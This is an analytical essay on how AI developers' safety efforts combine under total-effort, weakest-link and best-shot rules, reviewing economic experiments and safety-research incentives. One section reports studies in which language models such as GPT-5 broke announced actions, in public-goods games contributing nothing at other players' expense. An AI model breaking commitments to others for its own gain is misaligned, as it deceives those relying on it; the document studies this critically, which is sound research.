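The low-stakes developer has good reason to resist the optimum, though. Its payoff would fall from 0.31 to −0.33, while each of the others would gain 2.36. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to his 1983 paper, compared the range between the two preferred levels to a "contract curve", along which one party can gain only at the other's expense. The high-stakes developers could easily afford to compensate the low-stakes one, but Varian's model has no such payments. (Varian does derive fines and liability rules that would induce the right effort, and they differ between total effort and weakest link.)

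If the low-stakes developer also valued success at 10, all the developers would prefer the same level, 2.30, and their interests would no longer conflict. That level would also be best for the group, which weighs a total value of 40 against a total cost of 4. The best equilibrium would then be the optimum, with a 0.90 chance of success, because no developer can leave the work to another.

But any lower level of effort is also an equilibrium if all four supply it. If the other three supply 1 unit each, the fourth does best to supply 1. If they supply nothing, it does best to supply nothing too, and all four end up with a payoff of 0 instead of 6.70. *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) proves that, in general, the equilibria are all the cases in which everyone contributes the same amount, from zero up to the lowest preferred level.

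Varian thinks it is natural to expect the best of these equilibria, since everyone prefers it. Cornes and Hartley object that experiments have not confirmed this. A developer might hesitate even if it agrees that this equilibrium is best, because if it supplies 2.30 units and someone else supplies nothing, it loses 2.30 for no benefit. If each of the others will supply either 2.30 units or nothing, the developer should contribute only if it thinks there is at least a 26% chance that all of them will supply 2.30.

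*Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) offers a way around this distrust, in which each player commits in advance to a rule for responding to the others instead of choosing an amount to invest. The paper highlights the rule of matching the lowest investment, because a player bound by it never invests effort that someone else's inaction makes useless. In weakest-link games where investing is especially risky, the paper proves that matching does at least as well as any other rule, provided that the other players' rules never cut their investment when others invest more. The players would still need a way to observe each other's investments and enforce the rules, which is easier when the investment is a deposit of money than when it is careful engineering.

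Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, analyse a weakest-link good whose contributors each know only their own costs. They find several equilibria even when the contributors start out alike, and the best of these is inefficient. The match between equilibrium and optimum for identical developers therefore also depends on their knowing that they are identical.

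### Best shot

Varian calls best shot "equivalent to the linear case", meaning total effort, and adds that obviously only the actor with the highest ratio of value to cost will contribute. He is right about the optimum, because under both rules the group does best with a total of 3.47 units and a 0.97 chance of success, and it loses nothing if one developer does all the work.

Total effort and best shot have different equilibria, however. Consider two developers, A and B, who value success at 9 and 10, and suppose A supplies its preferred level of 2.20. Under total effort, B adds about 0.11 to reach its own preferred level of 2.30. A can then cut back by 0.11, B makes up the difference, and so on until B supplies everything. Under best shot, B can't add to A's effort and can improve on it only by supplying a higher level alone. Supplying 2.30 would raise the chance of success from 0.89 to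 0.90, which is worth about 0.11 to B but costs 2.30. B does better to contribute nothing, so A can remain the sole provider. B can also be the sole provider, in which case A contributes nothing.

Cornes and Hartley derive the general condition: an actor can be the sole provider if no other actor would prefer to replace its effort with their own. In this example, a developer that values success at 10 gets 6.70 by doing the job itself. It gets 7.5 by leaving the job to a developer with a value of 4, but only 5 by leaving it to one with a value of 2. A sole provider therefore needs a value of at least about 3.03. The original low-stakes developer falls below this threshold, while any of the three high-stakes developers can be the sole provider. The equilibrium in which those three split the work equally has no counterpart here. Three separate efforts of 0.77 would give a chance of success of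 0.54 instead of 0.90.

The developers then face the problem of who will provide the good. A high-stakes developer gets 6.70 if it does the work and 9 if another does, so each would prefer to wait. They may all wait too long, or two may unknowingly do the same work.

Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, examine a small game with the same difficulty. If one of two identical players contributes, it gets 1 and the other gets 3. If both contribute they get 2 each, and if neither does they get nothing. If each privately tosses a coin to decide, nobody contributes in a quarter of cases and the average payoff is 1.5 per player. A shared signal that names one player at random to contribute would raise the average to 2. Both would have reason to follow it, because the named player would get nothing if it held back, and the other would get 2 instead of 3 if it contributed. Arce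 and Sandler suggest that a treaty or an alliance could send such signals without having to force anyone to comply.

A payment can also determine who provides the good. In Cornes and Hartley's example, two players each have an income of 8, and each player's payoff is its remaining income multiplied by the level of the good. If player 1 provides the good, it spends 4 and gets 16, while player 2 gets 32. If player 1 first gives 4 units of income to player 2, player 2 becomes the only possible provider and spends 6. The payoffs rise to 24 for player 1 and 36 for player 2. This works because richer players want more of the good. In Varian's model, an unconditional gift of money would not change anyone's effort.

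### More actors

Adding developers changes the chance of success differently under each of the three rules, as the table shows. In the first three columns of results, every developer values success at 10. In the last column, each developer has an independent 10% chance of valuing it at only 2, and each figure is an average over the possible groups.

| Number of developers | Total effort, equilibrium | Total effort, optimum | Weakest link, best equilibrium | Weakest link with a 10% chance of low stakes, best equilibrium |
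|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.975 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.995 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

Under the total-effort rule, adding identical developers doesn't change the equilibrium level of total effort. Each newcomer would stop contributing at the same total as everyone else, so it either free-rides or displaces someone else's effort. But the optimal total rises because each unit of effort benefits more developers, so the shortfall grows.

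Under the weakest-link rule, a larger group of identical developers has the same best equilibrium and the same optimum as a smaller one. If developers differ, a larger group is more likely to include one that cares little or faces high costs, and the best equilibrium depends on the least willing member. The optimum depends only on the group's average value and average cost, so adding a developer that cares very little barely changes a large group's optimum but can greatly lower its best equilibrium. The total-effort rule has the opposite tendency, because a larger group is more likely to include a developer that cares a lot and has low costs.

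Trust also becomes harder to maintain in larger weakest-link groups. The developer that had to be 26% sure that everyone else would make full effort must, if the others decide independently, be about 63% sure of each one when there are three others, 86% when there are nine, and almost 99% when there are 99. The table leaves this out because its figures are based on developers finding the best equilibrium.

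Best shot has the same optimum as total effort, and if the developers agree on who will do the work, it also has the same equilibrium chance of success in the cases above. If they can't agree, and each can only do the full 2.30 units of work or nothing, there is an equilibrium in which each developer works with the same probability. In that equilibrium, the chance that nobody does the job rises with the number of developers, from about 7% with two to 16% with four and 22% with ten. This is because a developer is indifferent between working and waiting only if there is a 26% chance that none of the others will work. That figure is the same for any group size, but each developer is less likely to do the job itself in a larger group.

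Varian's model predicts little free riding under the weakest-link rule and a great deal under the total-effort and best-shot rules. Harrison and Hirshleifer also expected the least free riding under weakest link and the most under best shot, and their experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* strongly confirmed this.

### Moving in sequence

So far the developers have all chosen at once. If they choose in turn and can see earlier choices, the best weakest-link equilibrium becomes the only one. With four developers that each value success at 10, the first can supply 2.30 units knowing that it is in the others' interest to match it. But choosing in turn doesn't raise any developer's stake in success. In the original example, the first developer supplies only 0.69 because the low-stakes developer won't supply more, and the chance of success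 stays at 0.50.

Under total effort, the first mover can push the work onto someone else. Suppose one developer values success at 10 and another at 4. If they choose at the same time, the keener one supplies 2.30 and the chance of success is 0.90. If the keener one moves first and supplies nothing, the other will supply its own preferred level of 1.39, which gives a chance of success of 0.75. The keener developer then gets 7.5 instead of 6.70, so it chooses to supply nothing. This strategy works because moving first commits the keener developer to its choice. If both chose at once, it could not credibly refuse to help.

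Varian concludes that having actors move in sequence never raises reliability in this case and sometimes lowers it. Among the possible sequences, reliability is highest when the actor with the lower ratio of value to cost goes first, because it will contribute nothing and the other actor will then have to do the work. In the four-developer example, the order changes who does the work but not the reliability, since no high-stakes developer would leave the work to the low-stakes one.

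He treats best shot the same way as total effort. Under best shot, the order of moves determines who provides the good, but it favours whoever moves first. In the earlier example with A and B, the developer that moves first contributes nothing, and the other provides the good.

In AI supply chains, one company often trains a general-purpose model before others adapt it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a generalist that invests first in performance and safety, followed by specialists whose costs depend on the levels the generalist reached. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) also has the provider of a foundation model choose its safety investment first. Its customers are competing firms, such as travel agencies that use the model as a chatbot. These firms can do further safety training on their private data or pay the provider to do more.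 The paper assumes that the provider is not liable for accidents and suffers no direct damage to its reputation from them, so it gains from safety only through its business with the firms.

If the safety work of the provider and its customers adds together, Varian's result suggests that a provider that moves first will leave as much as it can to the customers. This is wasteful if one improvement to the underlying model could have spared each customer the same repair. If customers cannot repair certain faults, the system is closer to a weakest link, and their extra effort won't make up for the provider's neglect. Varian's result also assumes that customers can see how much safety work the provider has done before they choose their own, but a firm that buys access to a model often can't.

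### Between the three rules

Few real cases are exact sums, minimums or maximums. Cornes and Hartley work with a general family that contains all three. Leaving out the weights that they attach to each actor, it is

F = (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ)^(1/r)

The formula gives the ordinary sum when r = 1. It approaches the minimum as r falls towards minus infinity and the maximum as r rises towards infinity. It is undefined at r = 0. The table uses the earlier efforts of 2, 5 and 8.

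| r | Level of the good | Effect of a little extra effort by the actor at 2, compared with the actor at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 2.00 | About 4 million times as large |
| −1 | 1.21 | 16 times as large |
| 1 | 15 | The same |
| 2 | 9.64 | A quarter as large |
| 10 | 8.01 | About 1/260,000 as large |

The level does not rise steadily with r, and at r = −1 it is below the minimum. If each effort had a weight of one third, the level would rise steadily from 2 to 8, passing through the average instead of the sum. The last column is more informative because it shows whose extra effort matters most.

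Economists call a good weaker-link when r is below 1, so that the smallest contributions have the largest marginal effect, and better-shot when r is above 1, so that the largest contributions do. Arce and Sandler's examples of weaker-link goods include pest control and protection against computer viruses on a network, where one careful user helps a little even if others are careless. For better-shot goods, they cite the Salk and Sabin polio vaccines, since the second-best vaccine was also useful.

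Cornes and Hartley show that the equilibria of a good close to the weakest link can differ substantially from those of the exact case. Their smooth family has only one equilibrium when r is below 1. This equilibrium does not converge to the best weakest-link equilibrium as r falls towards minus infinity, where the good becomes an exact weakest link. It also gets worse as more actors join.

The same reasoning applies to four developers that all value success at 10. If all four add a unit of effort, F rises by about one unit, and each developer's own unit accounts for about a quarter of that. The developers stop adding effort when the chance of failure is 4 in 10, so the chance of success is about 0.60 instead of 0.90. With eight developers it is 0.20, and with ten nobody makes any effort. Under the exact minimum, F drops by a full unit when one developer falls one unit below the others, which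 gives each developer a reason to match the rest. With slight smoothing, the others' efforts partly make up for a small shortfall, so developers have an incentive to free ride again.

Hirshleifer suggested another rule that lies between the sum and the minimum. He ranked the contributions from smallest to largest and gave them descending weights. Suppose the smallest of the four developers' efforts has a weight of 1 and each of the others has a weight of 0.2. A developer that drops below the rest still lowers F by the full amount, but one that goes above them now raises it a little. The chance of success is then between 0.50 and 0.90 in every equilibrium. Doing nothing is no longer an equilibrium, because the first unit of effort is worth about 2 to the developer that supplies it and costs 1.

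Both versions are plausible ways to soften a weakest link, but one removes the best equilibrium and the other removes the worst ones. So even if we know that a safety problem is roughly a weakest link, we can't predict how developers will behave without knowing how much damage a developer does if it falls slightly behind the others.

For rules between total effort and best shot, the extreme case is a better guide. Cornes and Hartley prove that, for one common type of preferences, the equilibria are the same as under best shot once r is high enough, apart from borderline cases.

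Incentives also depend on how quickly the benefits level off. Arce and Sandler compare three games in which two players can each contribute 0, 1 or 2 units at a cost of 2 per unit. The table shows each player's benefit before subtracting the cost of its own units.

| Efforts | Weaker link, benefits level off slowly | Weaker link, benefits level off quickly | Better shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
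| 1 and 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 and 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 and 0 | 3 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 2 and 1 | 6 | 6.5 | 9 |
| 2 and 2 | 8 | 8 | 10 |

The first game has seven equilibria, including one in which each player contributes 2 units and gets 4 after costs. Several of them depend on ties, so a small change in the numbers could remove them. In the second game, the only equilibria without randomising have one player contributing 1 unit and the other contributing nothing. The contributor gets 1 and the other player gets 3, although both could have had 4. The other player contributes nothing because matching the unit would raise its benefit only from 3 to 4, at a cost of 2.

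Like the best-shot game, the better-shot game has equilibria in which one player contributes 2 units and the other contributes nothing. It also has equilibria in which one contributes 2 and the other 1, which Arce and Sandler call "easy riding" because the smaller contributor still gives something. The larger contributor's payoff is 5 in these equilibria, instead of 3 when the other player gives nothing, and the smaller contributor's payoff is 7 either way. Under an exact best-shot rule, the smaller contributor's unit would have achieved nothing.

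Threshold goods fall outside this family. Efforts add up, but they achieve nothing until the total reaches some minimum. Suppose the four original developers need a shared test facility that costs 12 and is useless with less funding. The three high-stakes developers value it at 10 each and the low-stakes one at 2. No developer would fund it alone, so it is an equilibrium for all four to contribute nothing. Contributions of 4, 4, 4 and 0 are also an equilibrium, because any high-stakes developer that withdrew its 4 would lose a facility worth 10 to it. So are contributions of 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 1.5. An equal split of 3 each is not, because the low-stakes developer would pay 3 for something worth 2 to it.

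If the facility cost only 8, a high-stakes developer would pay for it alone rather than go without. It would then no longer be an equilibrium for all four to contribute nothing, but each high-stakes developer would have a reason to wait for another to pay.

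## What experiments with people and language models find

The predictions so far assume that each developer works out its best reply and expects the others to do the same. Economists test such predictions with games in which volunteers make choices and are paid according to a payoff formula. More recently, researchers have had language models play the same games.

Harrison and Hirshleifer wanted to explain why people contribute far more to shared goods than the standard theory predicts. They suspected that this was partly because contributions to many real goods don't simply add up. They predicted that free riding would be least under weakest link and greatest under best shot. *Excludability* (Croson, Fatas and colleagues, 2015) reports that their players acted in pairs. The prediction found strong support in games where the two players moved in turn. When both had to choose at once, they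 made only partial progress towards the theoretical ideal.

Taking turns makes the prediction easier to confirm, because a first mover can count on being matched under weakest link and can leave the work to the other player under best shot. Croson and colleagues write that before their experiment, researchers had studied best shot only with two players who moved in turn. The early experiments therefore provide little evidence about how several developers would act when each decides without seeing what the others have done.

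### Why large groups slide to the lowest effort

The best-known experiment on larger weakest-link groups is by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Groups of 14 to 16 people played ten rounds without talking. In each round, everyone chose an effort from 1 to 7 and earned, in dollars,

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

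Each player earns $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1. As usual in a weakest-link game, everyone choosing the same number is an equilibrium, whatever the number, and here everyone prefers 7. In the first round, about a third of the players chose 7 and hardly anyone chose 1. By the tenth round, about seven in ten chose 1. But when the same two people played together repeatedly, most pairs reached 7 and stayed there.

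A player who chooses 7 when the lowest effort is 4 earns $0.70, and would have earned $1.00 by choosing 4. She therefore has good reason to choose 4 in the next round. Someone who expects a further drop will choose 3, which becomes the minimum. In this way the group can end up at 1 even if nobody is selfish or confused.

As with the developers earlier, a player in a larger group needs more trust in each of the others. If the others will each choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 is worthwhile only if there is at least an even chance that all of them choose 7. A player with one partner therefore has to be at least 50% sure that the partner will choose 7. In a group of 15 whose members decide independently, a player has to be about 95% sure of each of the others.

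Patience is also less risky in a pair. A player who stays at 7 while her partner is at 1 gives up 60 cents that round, but if her partner then moves up to 7, she gains 60 cents in every later round. In the larger group, she gains nothing if even one of the 14 other players stays at 1.

Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, likewise attributes the pattern to uncertainty about what others will do, and notes that traditional methods for choosing among equilibria do not explain it. At least for large groups that cannot talk, this counts against Varian's view that it is natural to expect the best equilibrium.

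### When nobody knows how much is enough

Van Huyck and his co-authors told their players exactly what each effort would yield, but in AI safety nobody knows how much testing or security will prevent a disaster. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) studied this kind of uncertainty in *One bad apple spoils the barrel*, with 580 students in Vienna in groups of ten.

Each student had 20 tokens and could contribute any number of them. The first ten tokens a student contributed cost 10 cents each, and the rest cost 50 cents each. Every contributed token paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group missed a threshold, every member lost €15. Under the weakest-link rule, each of the ten members had to reach the threshold individually, while under the total-effort rule only their combined contributions had to reach it.

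In some groups, the students knew the threshold was 150 tokens in total, or 15 each. In others, they knew only that it was equally likely to be any value between 100 and 200 in total, or between 10 and 20 each. They first played without communicating. Then, without learning the result, they moved to new groups, where each student posted a non-binding pledge and a proposal for the group's total before playing again.

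In theory, the uncertainty should do more damage under total effort, where one more token raises the chance of success by about 1 percentage point, worth 15 cents to the contributor. Adding the 5-cent return brings this to 20 cents, less than the 50 cents an eleventh token costs. Under weakest link, if everybody gives 15 tokens, a member who drops to 14 saves 50 cents but lowers the chance of success by 9 percentage points, which costs her about €1.36. It is therefore an equilibrium for everyone to give the same number of tokens, anywhere from 10 to 20.

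The students did the opposite:

| Rule and threshold | Chance of success, no pledges | Chance of success, with pledges | Members giving under 15 tokens, with pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link, known | 30% | 90% | 1% |
| Weakest link, uncertain | 2% | 15% | 17% |
| Total effort, known | 30% | 60% | 14% |
| Total effort, uncertain | 37% | 50% | 32% |

Harrison and Hirshleifer's prediction holds up well for individuals. With pledges, fewer members gave low amounts under weakest link than under total effort, whether or not they knew the threshold. But a little free riding does the most damage under weakest link, and when members didn't know the threshold, the weakest-link groups still did far worse than the total-effort groups.

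In the uncertain weakest-link game, 5% of the students gave nothing. If each of ten members has a 5% chance of giving nothing, about 40% of groups will include at least one such member. In the experiment, 40% of the groups were certain to fail because somebody gave less than 10. If the outcome depended on total effort, other members could partly make up for a low contribution.

Even slight uncertainty about the threshold made success less likely. When the threshold could be 14, 15 or 16 tokens per member, the weakest-link groups' average chance of success with pledges was 46%, although success would have been guaranteed if every member had given 16. That was one token more than in the game with a known threshold, and the extra token would have cost each member only 50 cents, before any return.

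Pledges helped under both rules, and helped most in the weakest-link groups that knew the threshold. A likely reason is that a known threshold gives everyone the same obvious number to promise. The students mostly kept their promises, and were more likely to if others had made similar ones.

The results for total effort are less certain. Earlier experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg found that uncertainty reduced success under total effort from 80% to 7%. Their subjects had played five practice rounds and seen how others behaved, and they kept less closely to their pledges. Carlsson and colleagues cannot say for certain why the two studies' results differ. Carlsson's team also had only eight to ten groups for each version of the game. The drop from 90% to 15% under weakest link is too large to attribute to chance, but the exact percentages could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

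### Excluding the lowest contributor

All these players shared in the good whether or not they had contributed. Croson and colleagues varied excludability and the aggregation rule together, with 272 economics students in Valencia. Teams of four stayed together for ten rounds, followed by a surprise second set of ten. Each member started a round with an endowment e, contributed xᵢ and earned

(e − xᵢ) + 2F

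Here F is the average, lowest or highest contribution in the team, depending on the rule. The average corresponds to the total-effort rule because it is the sum of the contributions divided by four.

In the first condition, everyone received 2F. In the second, whoever contributed least did not receive this amount, unless all four had contributed the same. The third also excluded the lowest contributor, but divided the forfeited share among the others.

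Suppose the endowment is 10, three members contribute all of it and the fourth contributes 2. In the table, exclusion means the second condition.

| F is the | Value of F | Each full contributor earns | Low contributor earns without exclusion | Low contributor earns with exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 8 | 16 | 24 | 8 |
| Lowest | 2 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Highest | 10 | 20 | 28 | 8 |

Under the average and highest rules, exclusion turns the low contributor from the best-paid member into the worst-paid, and teams in the experiment moved almost immediately to full contributions. But under the lowest rule, the excluded member still earns twice as much as the others, because her contribution of 2 determines what they receive. Some of the top contributors soon cut back, and the teams got stuck at low effort.

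Sharing out the forfeited money greatly increased contributions under the lowest rule too. If all four members contribute 2, each earns 12. If one member alone raises her contribution to 3, she earns only 11 under simple exclusion. With redistribution, she also collects the other three members' shares and earns 23, so everyone wants to contribute slightly more than the rest.

Higher contributions can leave the team worse off, though. Under the highest rule, a team of full contributors earns 80 in total. If one member contributed everything and the others nothing, with nobody excluded, the team would earn 110. Exclusion ended free riding, but three members then made contributions that added nothing. A club of AI developers would duplicate work in the same way if it admitted only developers that had each built their own version of a tool, when the club needed only one version.

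Excluding someone from the benefits of a weakest-link good does not stop that person from being the weakest link. Croson and colleagues cite an experiment by Riedl and others in which people chose whom to play a weakest-link game with. A low contributor whom nobody chose no longer lowered the minimum for the rest. Groups did much better, and the people left out learned to contribute more. A chemical plant can drop a careless supplier in this way, but a country cannot choose to be unaffected by a pandemic that started elsewhere. (Which kinds of exclusion are available in AI is a question for the discussion of remedies.)

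### Language models in the same games

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, had 41 open-weight models play six games. Normally there were ten players, in two groups of five, and five rounds. In the weakest-link game, each player chose an effort from 0 to 10 and received

2 × (lowest effort among all ten) − (own effort)

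In the public-goods game, each player divided ten tokens between keeping them, a pool for its own group and a pool for everyone. If player i kept kᵢ tokens, the group's pool held G and the common pool held W, the player received

kᵢ + 2G/5 + 1.5W/10

Each token a player puts in the group's pool is worth 2 to the group but only 0.4 to that player, so a selfish player keeps all their tokens.

The models came close to the best collective outcome in 64% of weakest-link results and only 2.4% of public-goods results, which fits the theory. Kumar and colleagues say that human groups usually settle at efforts of only about 3 or 4 in weakest-link games, but this comparison favors the models. The models were told that everyone would do best if all players chose 10. A single model also seems to have played all ten parts in each run, which makes the other players much easier to predict than strangers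 would be.

Some small models, such as Qwen3-4B, chose efforts close to 10 and also took nearly as much as they could from a shared resource. In another game they gave about nine tokens a round to a fund that needed 1.25 from each player. They seem to have favoured large numbers whatever the game.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested whether language models keep public promises. They gave each of nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rules of a one-shot game, an announcement of what it would do, and the other players' announcements. The model then chose its action in private. Across six games and groups of three to five players, the models chose a different action from the one announced in 56.6% of scenarios.

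In the weakest-link game, effort ran from 0 to 5 and the payoff was

3 × (lowest effort) − 2 × (own effort)

In the public-goods game, each of n players had 5 tokens and contributed aᵢ of them, for a payoff of

(5 − aᵢ) + 1.5 × (sum of all contributions)/n

The table shows how often each model broke its announcement in groups of three. A harmless break is one that raised the model's own payoff without lowering the group's minimum, assuming the others did as they had announced.

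| Model | Weakest link, all breaks | Weakest link, harmless breaks | Public goods, all breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 50% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 64% | 61% | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-5-mini | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78% | 78% | 50% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 53% | 33% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B | 50% | 42% | 83% |
| Qwen3-30B | 3% | 3% | 0% |

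GPT-5 broke its announcements in 83% of cases, or five in six, in both games, but for very different reasons. In the weakest-link game, we would see this rate if a model always matched the lowest effort the others had announced, since only one of its six possible announcements would agree with that choice. Such a model wastes no effort and hurts nobody. In the public-goods game, we would see the same rate if it always contributed nothing. Every broken announcement in that game raised the model's payoff at the others' expense. A total rate of broken promises is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how the players' efforts combine.

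Keeping a promise wasn't always the best choice either. In about 80% of weakest-link scenarios, Qwen3-30B stuck to the effort it had announced when a different effort would have raised its own payoff without hurting the group.

"Promise" is also too strong a word for these announcements, because the experimenters wrote them. The experimenters also instructed each model to maximise its final payout and set no penalty for breaking an announcement. When most models broke an announcement, their written reasoning contained little or no sign that they were aware of breaking a promise, so they may have treated the announcement as irrelevant to their task. The students in Vienna wrote their own pledges, so their better record is not evidence that people are more honest than language models.

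Kumar and colleagues also tested whether a model's play in the games predicted its work in a team. Teams of agents running on the same model analysed data and wrote a scientific report on a shared budget, and another model scored the reports from 0 to 1. After controls for general ability, one standard deviation more effort in the weakest-link game was associated with scores 0.019 higher for accuracy, but 0.039 lower for quality and 0.096 lower for completeness. The completeness result was no longer clearly different from zero under a second estimation method. Giving more to the group's pool in the public-goods game was associated with higher quality, but lower accuracy and completeness.

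These numbers are hard to reconcile with the paper's summary, in which models that coordinate well write better reports on all three measures. The analysis covers 3,473 team configurations, but each model has only one score per game, so it effectively compares 41 models using 11 characteristics to distinguish them. A company choosing a model for a team of agents could use the games as a cheap first check, but would still need to test it on the real task.

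### What carries over to developers and states

Only a few companies train the most capable models, so they are more like van Huyck's pairs or Croson's teams of four than like a group of 15. With van Huyck's payoffs, a player facing four others would have to be about 84% sure that each of them will do their part, instead of 95% in a group of 15. The small number of companies is encouraging only if no one else can do serious damage. If any company with last year's technology can cause the disaster, the relevant group is much larger.

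Developers and states also deal with each other for years. In the experiments, repetition helped pairs but harmed large groups, so repeated dealings alone are not enough to produce cooperation. Van Huyck's players also learned the exact lowest effort after every round, and the pairs' patience worked because each player could see whether the other had responded. A developer can see when a rival releases a model, but usually not how carefully the rival tested it.

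*Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1997) describes van Huyck's players as uncertain only about one another's choices. Developers are also unsure of their own costs, what the others want and how much safety is enough. The Vienna results suggest that uncertainty about how much safety is enough could do great harm to a weakest-link agreement, even among people who want it to succeed. They also suggest that agreeing on a definite level of precaution may be valuable even if nobody can prove it is the right one, although the experiment did not test this.

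A larger gap in the evidence is that Van Huyck, Carlsson, Croson and both teams working with language models didn't test unequal stakes. They gave every player the same payoff formula, and their weakest-link groups failed because people didn't trust each other to aim for a level that all of them preferred. In the earlier example of three high-stakes developers and one low-stakes developer, the low-stakes developer would prefer a lower level even with complete trust. Pledges may be enough to solve a lack of trust, but there is little reason to expect them to solve a difference in preferences, because the low-stakes developer would pledge less.

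Finally, a laboratory group that fails gets another round or, at worst, goes home with less money. The first round in Vienna, where the students had no practice and no chance to talk, is the closest match to a disaster that nobody can replay. Only 30% of groups succeeded in that round even when they knew the threshold. Companies and governments facing a real catastrophe would surely deliberate for longer than students facing a loss of €15, and that might prevent the kind of carelessness that caused many of the weakest-link groups to fail. But they would also face pressure to move first, which none of these games included.

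## Safety research: who benefits and whether one breakthrough is enough

The players in these experiments knew exactly how much of each contribution would come back to them. A developer deciding how much to spend on safety research has to guess its return, which varies greatly between kinds of research.

A developer that finds a way to make its model invent fewer facts gains a more reliable product and has fewer accidents to pay for. The rest of the benefit goes to others. The model harms fewer people who never bought it, even if the developer keeps the method secret. If the method becomes known, rivals can also use it without having paid for the research.

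When a firm earns a better reputation, part of the benefit goes to the firm and part to its competitors. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that customers notice the reputation of an industry more readily than the quality of a single product, so a careful firm shares the credit with careless ones, giving them a reason to free ride. However, Trout thinks consumers can judge everyday faults fairly well, because reviewers and public benchmarks expose them. Nobody knows how a catastrophe at one firm would affect the others' reputations, because none has happened yet.

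### Why a firm stops too early

Let x be the number of safety researchers a firm employs, B(x) the yearly benefit of their work to everyone including the firm, s the share of that benefit the firm keeps, and c the yearly cost of one researcher. The firm stops hiring where

sB′(x) = c

For everyone together, the best number is where B′(x) = c.

Suppose the total benefit from x researchers, B(x), is 8√x million dollars, and each researcher costs $1 million, including computing time. Total benefit minus cost is highest with 16 researchers, because the sixteenth adds slightly more than $1 million and the seventeenth slightly less. A firm that keeps half the benefit hires only 4. A fifth would add $1.89 million in total, but the firm would receive only $0.94 million of it. A firm that keeps a quarter of the benefit hires one.

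In this example, halving the firm's share of the benefit, s, cuts its research to a quarter. Another benefit curve would give different numbers, but a firm that keeps less than the whole benefit will generally stop its research too early. The size of s for different kinds of safety work therefore matters.

### Safety work that pays for itself

For some kinds, s is probably large enough. Trout's example is hallucination, a model's tendency to present made-up claims as fact. Unreliability keeps customers from using models in high-stakes work such as core financial services, so a firm that solved the problem would gain a substantial advantage over competitors. He expects competing firms to invest a good deal in preventing any accident that is frequent and costs customers money.

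He does not expect this for catastrophic risks. Work on a rare and uncertain event gives a firm no reliable advantage, and start-ups have to show investors rising revenue long before such work could pay off. A firm also has to pay for exploratory research in advance, whether or not anything comes of it, and a successful idea spreads easily to rivals.

The table extends this reasoning to five kinds of work.

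| Work | What the developer keeps | What reaches others | Will competition pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing made-up answers | Customers who need reliable answers | Methods that rivals can copy | Mostly |
| Stopping hidden instructions from hijacking an AI agent | Business customers who would otherwise not trust the agent | Safety for people whose data the agent handles | Probably, where customers notice |
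| Testing for rare, catastrophic abilities | Some protection from lawsuits and government orders | A lower risk for everyone | Probably too little |
| Exploring new ways to build safe systems | A head start if the idea works | Most of the benefit, once others learn of it | Probably far too little |
| Finding ways to verify a rival's claims | Little, until rivals accept the method | A basis for agreements | Hardly at all |

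Trout's evidence for the neglect of catastrophic risks is suggestive at best. He cites reports that leading firms rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release, and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on control of future superhuman systems. In a survey of machine-learning experts, 70% said that safety research should have more or much more priority. When the survey's examples of such research included everyday problems like biased decisions, about as many people wanted more priority, but fewer wanted "much more". Trout infers that catastrophic risks are the most neglected. But the survey measures what experts want, not what firms spend. Trout also works for a company that insures AI systems, and his article favours compulsory insurance, so he has some interest in finding a market failure.

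Governments can increase the share of safety research's benefits that a developer keeps. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's model Fable 5 in June 2026, within days of its release, citing national security. If a government can stop sales, a developer has a commercial reason to show that its model won't contribute to a catastrophe. But this incentive mainly rewards research that addresses the government's current concerns, a narrower category than research that lowers the risk.

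### What the figures on money and papers show

Outsiders cannot tell how much laboratories spend on safety, because the companies don't publish comparable budgets. Donations are easier to trace. Coefficient Giving, by far the largest donor in the field, gave roughly $400 million for AI safety in 2025, judging by its public grant lists. That fits Olson's expectation that the largest member of a small group will bear a disproportionate share of the cost.

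The research non-profit FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had obtained more than $30 million in commitments during 2025. Adding this to the donors' figures would count Coefficient Giving's money twice, because it is one of FAR.AI's supporters. The commitments may also cover more than one year of spending.

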